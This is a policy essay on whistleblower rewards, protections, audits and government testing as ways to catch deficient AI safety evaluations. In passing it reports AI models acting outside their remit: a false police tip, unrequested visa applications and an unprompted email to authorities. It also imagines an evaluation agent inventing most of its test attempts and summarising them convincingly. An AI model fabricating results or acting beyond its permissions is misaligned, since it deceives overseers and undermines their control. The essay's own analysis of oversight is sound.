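*Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office From 30 Case Studies* (Beri and Baker, 2026) examines what moves people to report and what holds them back. Beri and Baker drew 30 cases at random from two public lists of notable whistleblowers, one from the Government Accountability Project and the other from Wikipedia. The cases run from 1978 to 2020 and cover 15 industries. For each case, the researchers filled in 58 fields from interviews, news reports and academic work, which typically took 90 to 180 minutes.

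Many of the results are ranges because fields were left blank when the sources were unclear. At least 17 of the 30 whistleblowers (57%) suffered retaliation, and another three may have, which would raise the share to 67%. Harassment and unjust dismissal were the most common forms, and at least four people received death threats. Whistleblowing damaged the careers of 43% to 57% of the whistleblowers and helped those of 17% to 30%.

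At least 26 of the 30 whistleblowers (87%) had a partly moral motive. Ten had a grudge and eight hoped for money, often alongside other reasons. Only four had used a legal procedure that could have paid them, so the low figure for money is weak evidence of how people behave when a reward is available.

Only four (13%) sought anonymity. All four got it at first, but two later lost it. Beri and Baker attribute the low number mainly to their sources, because a story with a named hero is more likely to become famous, and partly to the stress whistleblowers are under when deciding what to do.

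Half of the 30 first reported the problem inside the organisation, but at least 83% eventually went outside it. At least 43% feared retaliation, and nearly as many (at least 40%) had to overcome doubt that anyone would act on their report. An authority can address that doubt without a new law by answering tips and showing that it understands them.

### What famous cases leave out

All 30 whistleblowers reported successfully, and the sample includes nobody who kept quiet, so the 87% with a moral motive is weak evidence that conscience makes people speak up. Suppose 100 employees each learn of a skipped test, 87 of them feel that it is wrong, and ten people chosen at random report it. On average, about 87% of those who report will have a moral motive, even though morality had no influence on who reported. To show that conscience matters, a researcher would have to compare whistleblowers with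 people who knew the same facts and said nothing. Beri and Baker looked at silent colleagues where they could, but found too little information to publish.

Kesselheim and colleagues interviewed pharmaceutical relators and also found mostly moral motives. But the main weakness of both this study and the first is that all the relators had won settlements.

The 57% retaliation figure could be too high or too low because the cases are famous. A dismissal makes a better story, so cases with retaliation may be more likely to become famous, but publicity may also make an employer more careful. Even a random sample of 30 would have a margin of error of about 18 percentage points. Also, 43% of the cases come from government, and the most common field is intelligence, which is very different from work on an evaluation team at an AI company.

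*How Costly is Whistleblowing?*, by Dey, Heese and Perez Cavazos, tracked up to 1,168 people who had filed False Claims Act suits, a larger and less famous group than Beri and Baker's. More than a third of the employees said in their lawsuits that the firm had fired them, and only 21% described no retaliation. These are one side's allegations, but they suggest that Beri and Baker's figure is not an exaggeration.

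The later consequences were milder. Among 89 whistleblowers with profiles on a professional networking site, the average person found a new job in about a year, and 52% moved to one at least as good. Compared with similar colleagues at the same firm, whistleblowers earned 7.3% to 8.6% less up to ten years later, or as much as $6,500 a year. Rank-and-file employees accounted for most of the loss, while middle and senior managers lost little.

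The researchers estimated income from the median in each person's neighbourhood, so they would have missed the losses of anyone who earned less but didn't move. They put the expected reward at about $140,000, enough to cover a loss of $6,500 a year for more than 20 years. An AI evaluator with a lot of equity could lose far more than $140,000 in a day.

### What Beri and Baker recommend

Beri and Baker's ten recommendations for an AI whistleblower office include paying whistleblowers a large share of the penalty and setting penalties high enough to cancel out what a company gains by breaking the law. They suggest paying more than the SEC's 30% if the penalties alone don't provide enough incentive. They base this advice more on economic research than on their 30 cases.

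A whistleblower program would forbid retaliation, preferably with officials looking for it before anyone complains, and offer witness protection to people threatened with violence. People should be able to send anonymous tips through a lawyer or an online platform. The office that receives them should have strong cybersecurity and enough staff and money to process tips well.

The remaining recommendations concern awareness, trust and advice. They include advertising the office through press releases and mandatory training, and seeking endorsements from officials and industry leaders. The training may be important, since Kim Gwang-ho learned about the American reward law from a course at Hyundai.

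An advice service would help insiders who can't tell whether they have seen a breach. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) warned that a company could release a model without following its own safety policy, create an obvious risk, and break no existing law. SB 53 has since made large developers follow their frameworks, but an evaluator at Tarnwick still has to work out whether the company's framework required the test it skipped. Few evaluators are lawyers, and asking Tarnwick's lawyers would reveal her concern to the company.

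Beri and Baker also warn against starting with extreme penalties and rewards, because companies might cite a very generous programme as a reason to resist audits. They prefer to expand gradually.

### How large a reward should be

In *Of Snitches and Riches* (2017), the law professor Yehonatan Givati works out the smallest reward a government can offer whistleblowers and still deter a violation. That reward should be larger when the violator gains a lot compared with the penalty, when the whistleblower has a lot to lose personally, or when a true report has a high chance of failing.

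False reports weaken deterrence when they lead officials to punish innocent companies. As a simplified example, suppose Tarnwick would earn an extra $5 million by skipping a test and launching early, and the penalty is $20 million. Skipping the test pays unless it raises the chance of a penalty by more than 25 percentage points. If officials never punish innocent companies, they need to catch guilty ones more than 25% of the time. If false tips lead them to punish innocent companies 10% of the time, they need to catch guilty ones more than 35% of the time. They therefore need more true reports, and may have to pay more to get them.

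False tips do the most harm when they fool the authority. Beri and Baker make the same point in reply to critics who cite the thousands of useless tips that agencies receive. With a penalty of $1 million, Tarnwick would gain by skipping the test even if officials caught it every time and never made a mistake, so no reward for whistleblowers could deter it.

A reward set as a share of the penalty also conflicts with Givati's first rule, which is that the reward should be large when the penalty is small compared with the gain. A percentage makes it small instead. Givati's example of what whistleblowers stand to lose fits AI well. Young employees at a start-up have more of their careers to lose than older ones about to retire from a car manufacturer, so they may need a larger reward.

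A larger reward is not always better. In Givati's earlier *A theory of whistleblower rewards* (2016), the best reward does not rise steadily with how much the whistleblower stands to lose or with the risk of false reports; each relationship reverses at some point. In the same model, rewards are better than hiring more investigators when the risk of a false report is small. That risk is more likely to be small for a tip about a missing test log than for one about whether a biology test was thorough enough.

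Spagnolo, Buccirossi and Immordino, in *Whistleblower Rewards, False Reports, and Corporate Fraud*, argue that governments have to balance rewards with punishments for false reports and with courts' standards of proof. They argue that both the rewards and the punishments should be larger if retaliation is severe, and that the system works only if courts are accurate enough. An authority that can't tell weak elicitation from a sound test would therefore be unwise to offer large rewards for tips about weak elicitation.

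Rewards for outside reports can also affect whether employees report problems internally. In the model of Iwasaki (2025), internal reporting first becomes more likely as the reward grows, then falls to zero. Managers could presumably repeat a skipped test within days of an internal complaint, so a very large reward might prevent some quick fixes. The SEC's rewards appear to be well below the level that would end internal reporting, since most insiders who received awards had first complained internally in the years for which it published figures.

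### Whether money weakens conscience

Critics of rewards worry that paying people to do the right thing makes them less willing to do it, an effect economists call crowding out. Beri and Baker cite work by Heyes and Kapur (2009) showing that the best policy depends on why people report, so it matters whether rewards have this effect.

Butler, Serra and Spagnolo (2017), in *Motivating Whistleblowers*, tested rewards for whistleblowing with 324 participants at a Californian university. In each session, six participants played the public and the rest formed firms of one manager and two employees. A manager could break the law to earn more for the firm, at a cost to every member of the public. Each employee said whether they would report a manager who did so. Reporting cost the employee $2.50 and the manager $7, and in half of the conditions it also earned the employee a $5 reward.

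The researchers also varied whether members of the public knew that the manager's conduct harmed them, and whether they could send the whistleblower a smiling or frowning face. In sessions with this option, the employees knew about it in advance.

| What the public knew and could do | Employees who would report without a reward | With a reward |
|---|---|---|
| Unaware of the harm, couldn't judge | 21% | 61% |
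| Unaware of the harm, could judge | 6% | 31% |
| Aware of the harm, couldn't judge | 25% | 19% |
| Aware of the harm, could judge | 22% | 55% |

Rewards substantially increased reporting in three of the four situations. In the fourth, reporting fell from 25% to 19%, which could easily be chance because there were only 144 employees across all eight conditions. Butler and colleagues nevertheless suspect that money may have displaced some people's wish to protect a public that knew it was being harmed. They found no sign that the prospect of public judgement made rewards less effective.

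A skipped AI test most resembles the experimental conditions in which the public was unaware of any harm. In those conditions, exposure to public judgement cut reporting by roughly half when there was a reward and by more than two-thirds when there wasn't. The researchers conclude that whistleblowers should get both money and protection from public attention when the harm is hard to see. This is the best experimental argument for combining an SEC-style reward with an AI Office-style anonymous inbox, but the participants were students who risked a few dollars and could not be fired.

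Feldman and Lobel's *The incentives matrix* (2010) used experimental surveys of more than 2,000 employees to compare rewards, protection, a legal duty to report and liability for staying silent. In some cases, offering money reduced the number who said they would report. The surveys asked about imagined situations, and people may act differently in real ones.

In *Reporting Peers' Wrongdoing*, Fiorin studied real, confidential reports by employees of Afghanistan's education ministry about whether colleagues had been absent from work. When employees heard examples of the penalties their colleagues might face, 15% reported an absence if offered no reward, but only 10% did if offered payment. When Fiorin guaranteed that the government would never see the reports, the reward raised reporting from 6% to 12%. Employees apparently disliked taking money for harming a colleague.

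An evaluator may hesitate to report a falsified score for fear of harming the colleague responsible. Fines under the American AI laws fall on the company, and an authority could emphasise this when it advertises for tips, but it couldn't promise that the company wouldn't fire the colleague. Beri and Baker cite a review by Wallmeier (2023), which found that rewards generally increase reporting in experiments but that the evidence on whether they crowd out intrinsic motivation is mixed. On balance, the research supports paying whistleblowers, particularly if the payment is private.

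Protecting whistleblowers can encourage claims without merit, according to *Whistleblowing* (Bigus and Momsen, 2023), a survey of the law and research. An employee who expects to lose her job for poor work might file a report first and then call the dismissal retaliation. Bigus and Momsen also doubt that bans on retaliation do much to encourage reporting, because working relationships rarely recover once colleagues know who reported.

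### When the money covers the risk

Even if California adopted the SEC's award percentages, a tip that led to the state's maximum penalty of $1 million would earn no more than $300,000. Suppose an evaluator would lose $2 million in equity by reporting, about what Kokotajlo stood to lose, and thinks she has a 20% chance of a 30% award. She can expect, on average, 0.2 × 0.3, or 6%, of the penalty. The penalty would have to exceed about $33 million for this to cover her loss.

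Raising her share wouldn't solve the problem, because even if California gave her the entire $1 million, a 20% chance of receiving it would be worth $200,000. Beri and Baker also advise keeping the reward below the penalty, since otherwise a company and an insider could arrange a violation, pay the fine and split the profit.

The result is very sensitive to what the whistleblower expects to lose. Let *L* be the value of her equity, *r* the chance of losing it, *m* the amount she would give up for her conscience, *q* the chance of an award and *s* her share. The penalty then has to exceed (*rL* − *m*) / (*qs*).

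| Situation | Penalty needed |
|---|---|
| She is certain to lose $2 million, with a 20% chance of a 30% award | $33 million |
| Her lawyer also takes a third of the award | $50 million |
| She has no lawyer to pay, but her share is only 10% | $100 million |
| Her share is 30%, and protection cuts the chance of losing the equity to 10% | $3.3 million |
| She has the same protection and would give up $150,000 for her conscience | $0.8 million |

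If a whistleblower is well protected and has a fairly ordinary conscience, even a penalty under California law could be enough to make reporting worthwhile for her. Cutting her risk of loss from 100% to 10% helps her as much as multiplying the penalty by ten, and it also helps people whose tips never lead to a fine. But a 10% risk is optimistic given how often whistleblowers report retaliation. A cautious person would also want the expected gain to exceed the expected loss, because losing most of her savings would hurt more than gaining the same amount would help.

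The European Union's fines are large enough for rewards to work without such favourable assumptions. At 3% of worldwide turnover, the maximum fine would exceed $33 million for any company with turnover above about $1.1 billion. However, the EU does not currently offer rewards, and the American states have neither rewards nor large fines.

Moral motives reduce the reward needed to get someone to report, but they don't make up for the equity that person may lose. An employee with savings and another job offer can afford to act on her conscience, but a colleague who supports a family on the same salary may not be able to, and that colleague might be the only person who saw the log showing the deficient test.

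### Who can judge a tip about a model test

An insider's 20% chance of an award depends partly on whether anyone at the authority understands her tip. Critics cited by Beri and Baker think the SEC has too few people to sort its tips, but an AI authority would probably be short of expertise rather than staff. If California received 50 tips a year about model testing, roughly the number NHTSA expects about vehicles, and each took a specialist a week to assess, one full-time specialist could handle them all.

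Finding that specialist would be harder. Beri and Baker cite Sam Altman's claim that Meta offered several OpenAI employees signing bonuses of $100 million, and no state can match even a small fraction of that. A state could hire academics or consultants by the day, but would have to check whether they also worked for the developer.

To check the tip that Tarnwick tested its 3 March checkpoint but released the one from 28 March, a lawyer can establish whether Tarnwick promised in the framework to test the release version. A specialist then has to decide which records would settle the matter, such as the evaluation log and the release record, and make sure the authority orders Tarnwick to preserve them before asking about them. After that, comparing the two checkpoint identifiers takes minutes. A tip about weak elicitation takes much more work to check, because the specialist has to examine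 the prompts, the tools and the number of attempts, and may need to repeat the test.

Anonymous tipsters could answer the specialist's questions through an inbox like the AI Office's. But some authorities give anonymous tips less attention, and Germany's 2023 whistleblower law requires its official reporting offices to put named reports first. Bigus and Momsen find no convincing evidence that anonymous reports are less credible.

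Tips can also expose trade secrets, and records of a biology evaluation may contain material that would be dangerous if misused. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) suggests programmes in which staff make narrowly defined reports that are not made public. An authority could follow this approach by asking for the name, date and location of a record before it accepts a copy. It should never need model weights to check whether a test took place, so it should tell tipsters not to send them.

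This advice would also protect the tipster. In the United States, removing an employer's documents can count as theft, according to Bigus and Momsen. The EU's Whistleblower Directive excuses some breaches of an employment contract committed while gathering evidence, but not crimes such as breaking through a security system. An evaluator who names a log she uses every day is much safer than one who gets into a manager's private folder to copy documents.

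### False tips written by machines

In July 2026, Anthropic's model Claude Haiku 4.5 submitted a false tip to a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders, as Fortune reported in October. The tip was marked as spam. The police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting the incident "unacceptable".

That tip did little damage, but it shows that a false report no longer requires a person with a grudge or a hope of payment. Detail is also a weaker sign of credibility than it used to be. Inventing a detailed account of a company's testing once took time and some knowledge of the subject, but a language model can now produce one in seconds, with checkpoint names, dates and a plausible committee meeting.

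An authority can still check the details against sources outside the tip. Tarnwick's public documents might confirm a model's release date, and an earlier filing might mention the committee. The authority can also ask an unexpected question about how the log is laid out, which a real insider can usually answer but a model fabricating a tip would have to guess. The answer only helps if the authority can check it, which may mean asking Tarnwick for a broad set of records.

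The SEC requires anonymous tipsters to have a lawyer if they want an award. Requiring a lawyer for anonymous tips about AI safety testing would filter out many machine-written ones, but it would also exclude insiders who can't find a lawyer, and California offers no reward that could pay for one. It might be better to let anyone submit a tip, use software to group near-identical submissions, and have a person read at least one from each group. The SEC already has some experience handling large numbers of submissions from its two prolific filers.

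### Immunity for honest mistakes

A version of NASA's reporting system could help with unintentional mistakes in evaluations. An engineer might discover after release that her team had tested the wrong checkpoint, or that a faulty time limit had stopped cyberattacks that would have succeeded, so they were recorded as failures. A shared report could warn other developers using the same testing software, which would have the same fault.

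Unlike a pilot's immunity, immunity for a false system card would have to cover the employer, which pays the fine. A state could promise not to fine a developer for an inadvertent error if it reported and corrected the error within, say, ten days of discovery. SB 53 already excuses false statements that were reasonable and made in good faith, so the added benefit to the company would be certainty. The evaluator would need a separate promise that her employer wouldn't discipline her, like the one airline staff get when a safety committee accepts their report.

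Confidentiality would be harder to provide than in aviation. NASA can delete a pilot's name from a report about a busy airport, and thousands of people could still have written it. Only a handful of companies train the most capable models, and perhaps five people at one of them would know about a particular time limit. An independent body could publish a description of the software fault that omits the model, date and score but still lets other teams check their own tests.

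Immunity of this kind would suit accidental errors and some cases of weak elicitation, where a team later realises that it should have tried harder. As in aviation, it would not help someone reporting deliberate falsification by her manager. A state would also have to exclude deliberate violations from the immunity. Otherwise, Tarnwick could skip a test, launch on time and report the omission the following week as an oversight.

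## What insiders cannot reveal, and what audits and outside tests add

Rewards, legal protection and anonymous inboxes work only if somebody inside the company knows that a test was deficient and thinks it matters. For some lapses no such person exists, and for others there may be only two or three.

### Weak tests that look adequate

Suppose nobody on Tarnwick's biology team knows a better way to test the model than asking its public version each question once. The evaluators follow the company's procedure and honestly record a low score. California could offer each of them $10 million and still get no tips, because as far as they know they have nothing to report.

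This is plausible in a young field. Ho, Martin and Tagal (2026), in *The Law of Evaluation*, call the practices for evaluating AI systems "strikingly thin" and say that people often rely on fixed benchmarks, internal demonstrations or short tests. Their paper covers AI systems of every kind, and teams that test for biological weapons are probably more careful than most. But those teams also have no agreed standard for when to stop testing. *The uncomfortable truth behind AI debate*, an opinion article in the Washington Examiner, argues that specialists can learn a great deal by attacking a model but still can't say when they have tested it enough to call it safe.

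Staff may also recognise a shortcut and think it is acceptable. People who think a developer is reckless are less likely to join it and more likely to leave, as David Robinson did before he criticised OpenAI in public. Those who stay may sincerely believe that six days of cyberattack testing were enough, and their equity gives them a financial motive to believe it.

Even a good tip can come too late. Testing may end only days before a launch, and an evaluator might need weeks to find a lawyer and decide what to do. The EU's AI Office then allows itself 14 days to decide whether it is the right authority to handle the tip. Tarnwick can still restrict access after a late tip if it runs the model on its own servers, but nobody can recall the weights once it has published them.

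### The odds that somebody reports

If *n* people know about a lapse and each reports it with probability *p*, independently of the others, the chance of at least one report is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. If *p* is 5%, an invented figure, that chance is about 64% with 20 people and 23% with five. For five people to match 20, each would have to be 18.5% likely to report.

The formula treats everyone who knows as a potential tipster, including the people responsible. If two of the five ordered Tarnwick's three successful cyberattacks dropped from the count, only three potential tipsters are left, and the chance of a tip falls to 14%.

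Colleagues don't decide independently whether to report. They have the same managers and similar contracts, and they all saw what happened to the last person who complained, so whatever keeps one of them quiet tends to keep the others quiet. Suppose that at half of all developers each person has a 10% chance of reporting, and at the other half nobody ever reports. The average is still 5%, but the chance of hearing about a lapse is lower than if each person everywhere independently had a 5% chance of reporting.

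| People who know | Everyone decides independently | Half of companies are silent | Everyone at a company acts alike |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 10% | 10% | 5% |
| 5 | 23% | 20% | 5% |
| 20 | 64% | 44% | 5% |
| 50 | 92% | 50% | 5% |

Extra witnesses don't help at a silent company, so in this example the chance can never rise above 50%. Treating witnesses as independent therefore usually gives too optimistic an estimate, and the error is largest for lapses that many people know about.

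The size of the group also affects *p*, because everyone in a large group may expect somebody else to report. The sociologist Andreas Diekmann modelled this in 1985 as the "volunteer's dilemma", in which everyone benefits if one person acts, but whoever acts bears a loss. If that loss is half of what each person gains, then in his model at least one person acts 75% of the time in a group of two, but only 52% of the time in a group of twenty.

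In a small group, managers can more easily work out who talked, so *p* may well be lowest where the fewest people know.

Colleagues can also make a report more likely by agreeing that one of them should speak, or by speaking together, as the 13 signatories of "A Right to Warn" did. But the shared pressure to keep quiet is probably stronger, since even raising the subject with a colleague is risky.

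### When AI agents run the tests

Developers now use AI agents to do some of the testing, so fewer people see how it is done. In October 2025 Anthropic released Petri, an open-source tool in which one model converses with the model being tested and another scores the transcripts. A researcher writes the instructions and reads the transcripts that look interesting. According to Reuters' sources, OpenAI staff already sometimes struggled to keep up with the results.

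Suppose 12 evaluators used to run Tarnwick's cyberattack test, and now two people supervise agents that do the same work. If each person has a 5% chance of reporting a lapse, the chance of at least one report falls from 46% to 10%.

An agent might also cut the test short on its own. If it makes six attempts, invents the other 34 and writes a convincing summary, both supervisors may believe they ran a full test, in which case no human has anything to reveal.

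Automation helps investigators in one way, because software can record every step an agent takes, which people rarely do for their own work, but somebody still has to keep and read those records. An agent could even report the lapse itself. In tests described in Anthropic's 2025 system card for Claude Opus 4, the model was given email access and told to act boldly, and it emailed the authorities about apparently falsified clinical-trial data. But Tarnwick could block such emails, and an official would have trouble telling a true report from a fabricated one like Claude Haiku 4.5's tip to the Philadelphia police.

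Singer and colleagues expect that California will have to respond to AI that fully automates AI research. At that point, there might be almost no insiders left to ask about a test. The SAFE AI Act, a bill before Congress, would let federal officials require developers to keep specified levels of human oversight (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026, *The strongest AI bills yet*). The requirement is meant to keep people in control of the technology, but it would also keep some people in place who could report on testing.

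### What other channels could catch

Several other ways of detecting deficient testing don't require an employee to take a risk. The table shows estimates of what each could catch at Tarnwick if no insider spoke up and the company gave honest access.

| Lapse | Comparing published documents | Audit against the framework | Government test of the model | Government evaluators inside the company |
|---|---|---|---|---|
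| Test skipped | Yes, if the section is missing | Yes | No, but it might find the danger that Tarnwick missed | Yes |
| Test stopped after six days | Only if the system card gives dates | Yes, from the logs | No | Yes |
| Wrong checkpoint tested | No | Yes, if the auditor compares the identifiers | Only if officials get the release version | Probably |
| Weak biology test | Sometimes, from the description of the method | Rarely, if the framework allows the method | Yes, if the official test is stronger | Yes, if they know a better method |
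| Successful attacks dropped | No | Yes, if the auditor recounts the attempts | Perhaps, if the official score is much higher | Probably |

Comparing documents takes the least work of these, and the Midas Project built its complaint about GPT-5.3-Codex this way. A federal bill from July 2026, the *FRONTIER Act* (U.S. Congress, 2026), would make it easier by requiring developers to publish their test summaries in a machine-readable format. A simple program could then flag a missing cyberattack section on the day of release, but it could not detect a false score.

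### Auditors by the end of the year

In September 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a White House commitment to independent audits and "robust internal controls" (Duball, *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*). In December, they agreed on deadlines with the White House's AI task force, the Super Intelligence Force (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*). By 31 December, each company is to hire an external auditor and form an internal team to monitor model safety. By 31 January, each is to have minimum internal standards for its safety controls and aims to have an independent board committee review compliance.

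The promises are voluntary, and the companies have set no date for the auditors to finish. An audit also helps detect deficient testing only if an authority learns the result, and the only review with a set date is by the company's own board. Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026) and other organisations had told Senate leaders in September that such commitments "reach only as far as tech companies will allow them to", and had asked for mandatory audits instead.

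The FRONTIER Act would require them. Representatives Jay Obernolte and Scott Franklin proposed it on 23 July, with Lori Trahan among the cosponsors, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). Trahan has since released a revised version without Obernolte's formal support, so the details may change.

Under the July text, a large developer would need an outside audit every year. "Large" means more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in spending on AI development over three years. The auditor would get access to the records, systems and staff it needs, and the developer could not make payment depend on the result. A violation could cost $1 million a day.

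The developer could still require the auditor to read documents on the developer's premises, without copying them or taking notes. These limits are reasonable for the results of a biological-weapons test, but they make it hard for the auditor to get a second opinion on a log. Like the Illinois audits, this one would measure the developer only against its own framework.

### Licensed verifiers

The largest developers, with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years, would also need an independent verification organisation, a private body licensed by the Commerce Department. The verifier would judge whether the framework itself was adequate, so it could object to Tarnwick's biology method even if everybody at Tarnwick approved of it.

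The verifier would report at least every six months, to the department and the company at the same time, so managers could not soften the report before officials saw it. The report would have to describe any material limit on the verifier's access. Officials could read the unredacted report and the evidence behind it, which no Illinois agency has an explicit right to do. They could also order an extra assessment at any time to check an earlier finding, and a tip about the 3 March checkpoint would be a good reason to do so.

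A verifier could lose its licence if a model it had approved turned out to be too dangerous, but the bill would protect it from nearly all lawsuits over the resulting catastrophe. AI verifiers would therefore face less legal pressure than financial auditors do.

It's also unclear what methods the verifiers would use. The Institute for Security and Technology's *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) finds that the severe-risk evaluations and third-party audits in OpenAI's proposed federal framework rely on methods that do not yet exist. The Washington Examiner article argues that this is a reason to license verifiers. It says the strongest independent testers, such as METR and Apollo Research, are small and depend on whatever access they can negotiate, and that a licensed industry would attract more money and talent to developing the missing methods. That may be right, but early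 auditors would still have to work without those methods.

Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act, introduced on 3 December according to Targeted News Service, also relies on verification organisations. Hashim and colleagues explain that it goes further than FRONTIER by requiring approval before a developer can release an advanced model. Under such a rule, Tarnwick would have to produce a cyberattack test result to get its licence, so it could skip the test only by lying or getting an exemption.

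### Government testers

President Trump's Executive Order 14409, signed in June 2026, told a group led by the National Security Agency to develop a framework for government access to models before release. *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* (De Mooy, 2026) puts the access period at up to 30 days. Tech Times' *Trump AI Order Creates Voluntary 30-Day Review Window for Frontier Models* (2026) reported that the arrangement was voluntary at the time and gave the government no power to block a launch. The arrangement seems to have become stricter since, because Hashim and colleagues write that MONITOR's licences would in effect formalise the administration's current approach.

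Officials who test a model themselves don't have to trust the developer's score. They could find a biological capability that Tarnwick's whole team had missed, which no tip could reveal. But the officials would learn little about what Tarnwick did by testing the model. If they find nothing dangerous, they won't learn that the company skipped its own test.

Officials could also repeat Tarnwick's mistake of testing a model that the public never uses. The company released its 28 March checkpoint the same day, so a 30-day pre-release review would have begun on 26 February, before even the 3 March checkpoint existed. To avoid this, officials would need to get the final version as well.

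In Volkswagen's diesel fraud, outside researchers detected the excess emissions without an insider's help, but an insider explained them. In 2014, researchers at West Virginia University reported that Volkswagen cars on ordinary roads emitted up to 35 times the legal limit of nitrogen oxides, although the cars had passed official laboratory tests. The company blamed technical problems for more than a year. Then, according to facts Volkswagen admitted when it pleaded guilty in 2017, an employee disobeyed his supervisors and told California regulators about the cheating software.

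Proposals for government testing have been before Congress for some time. The *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (U.S. Congress, 2025) would create a federal testing programme to give lawmakers data. The SAFE AI draft, which Hashim and colleagues consider the strongest of the current bills, goes much further. They report that it would put government evaluators inside AI companies to test models before any deployment, including internal use.

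An evaluator working in Tarnwick's building would notice that nobody had run the cyberattack test. Unlike Boeing's delegates, she would not depend on the company for her pay or promotion. Schiff had praised a similar idea in September, calling for "truly independent monitors within the AI companies" in *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands* (Schiff, 2026).

Regulators who have both inside access and tips can still be slow to act on misconduct, as a case from banking shows. American regulators keep examiners at the largest banks, and Wells Fargo had them while its staff were opening accounts that customers had not asked for. In a 2017 review of its own supervision, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency found that in early 2010 its examiners knew of 700 whistleblower complaints about sales practices. A senior manager told them that the bank's culture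 encouraged complaints. They believed this and did not investigate properly. The first large federal penalty came in 2016.

Most of the SAFE draft's measures would also not start until 18 months after it became law, although the Commerce Secretary could order an emergency halt almost immediately. In *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, 2026), Representative Don Beyer said the sponsors were still seeking advice on the text. Congress has passed none of these bills, and any that it doesn't pass by early January will lapse and have to be reintroduced.

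### Incident reports

An incident report can expose a bad test indirectly. If Tarnwick states in its system card that the model can't carry out cyberattacks and the model then carries one out, an official will want to know why the test didn't detect this ability.

In October, the Super Intelligence Force told developers to report rogue behaviour (Stan, 2026, *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*). The order followed an incident at Anthropic in which a model under test submitted visa applications, according to a State Department spokesman cited in *Trump AI directive sparks questions* (Gold, 2026).

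The FRONTIER Act would require developers to report an incident within 72 hours of having enough facts to reasonably believe it occurred. Unlike California's law, it would count any loss of control of a model as an incident, even if nobody was injured. OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face intrusion two or three days after its staff found signs of it, so this deadline might not have produced a faster report. Members of the public could also report incidents confidentially. Officials would have to review every report from a developer but could choose whether to review others.

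### Whether auditors would still need tips

Supporters of audits have a good case that audits would make tips secondary. ARI and its allies include mandatory audits in the minimum they want from Congress, but mention whistleblower protections only among other measures that deserve attention. An auditor comes every year, whether or not any employee is willing to report a problem. Four of Tarnwick's five lapses would show up in its records, and an auditor with full access could routinely check for all four. In the fraud data, auditors also exposed a larger share of cases after Congress tightened the rules in 2002, although the later cases were few.

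Auditors mostly see what the client shows them. HealthSouth, an American hospital company, exaggerated its profits by billions of dollars between 1996 and 2002. Its staff knew that the auditors, from Ernst & Young, did not examine certain entries below $5,000, so they kept the false entries below that amount. When a former bookkeeper emailed the auditors and named suspicious accounts, the auditors accepted the company's explanation. The fraud came out in 2003, after a former finance chief went to prosecutors.

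AI auditors faced a milder version of this problem when OpenAI limited METR and Redwood Research's analysis of the Hugging Face intrusion to one week of events.

Auditors also have limited time. Suppose Tarnwick says it ran 60 tests on a model. An auditor could quickly check that all 60 have a log, which would expose a skipped test. Recounting the attempts and comparing the checkpoints takes much longer, and she has time to do that for only six tests. If one score is false and she chooses the six at random, she has a 10% chance of picking it. A tip that names the test raises this to nearly 100%. American auditing standards require financial auditors to seek such information by asking managers whether any employee has alleged fraud.

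Audits can also produce tips, as an outside inspection eventually did in the Ranbaxy case. An evaluator who would never write to an attorney general might answer truthfully if an auditor asked her in private whether the team finished the cyberattack test. If interviews like this raised each person's chance of speaking from 5% to 18.5%, five people would be about as likely to expose the lapse as twenty who had to come forward on their own.

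An employee who reports to an external auditor would be taking a legal risk, because neither SB 53 nor California's older whistleblower law lists external auditors among the people to whom an employee can safely report. A state that wants auditors to hear from insiders would need to add them to the list.
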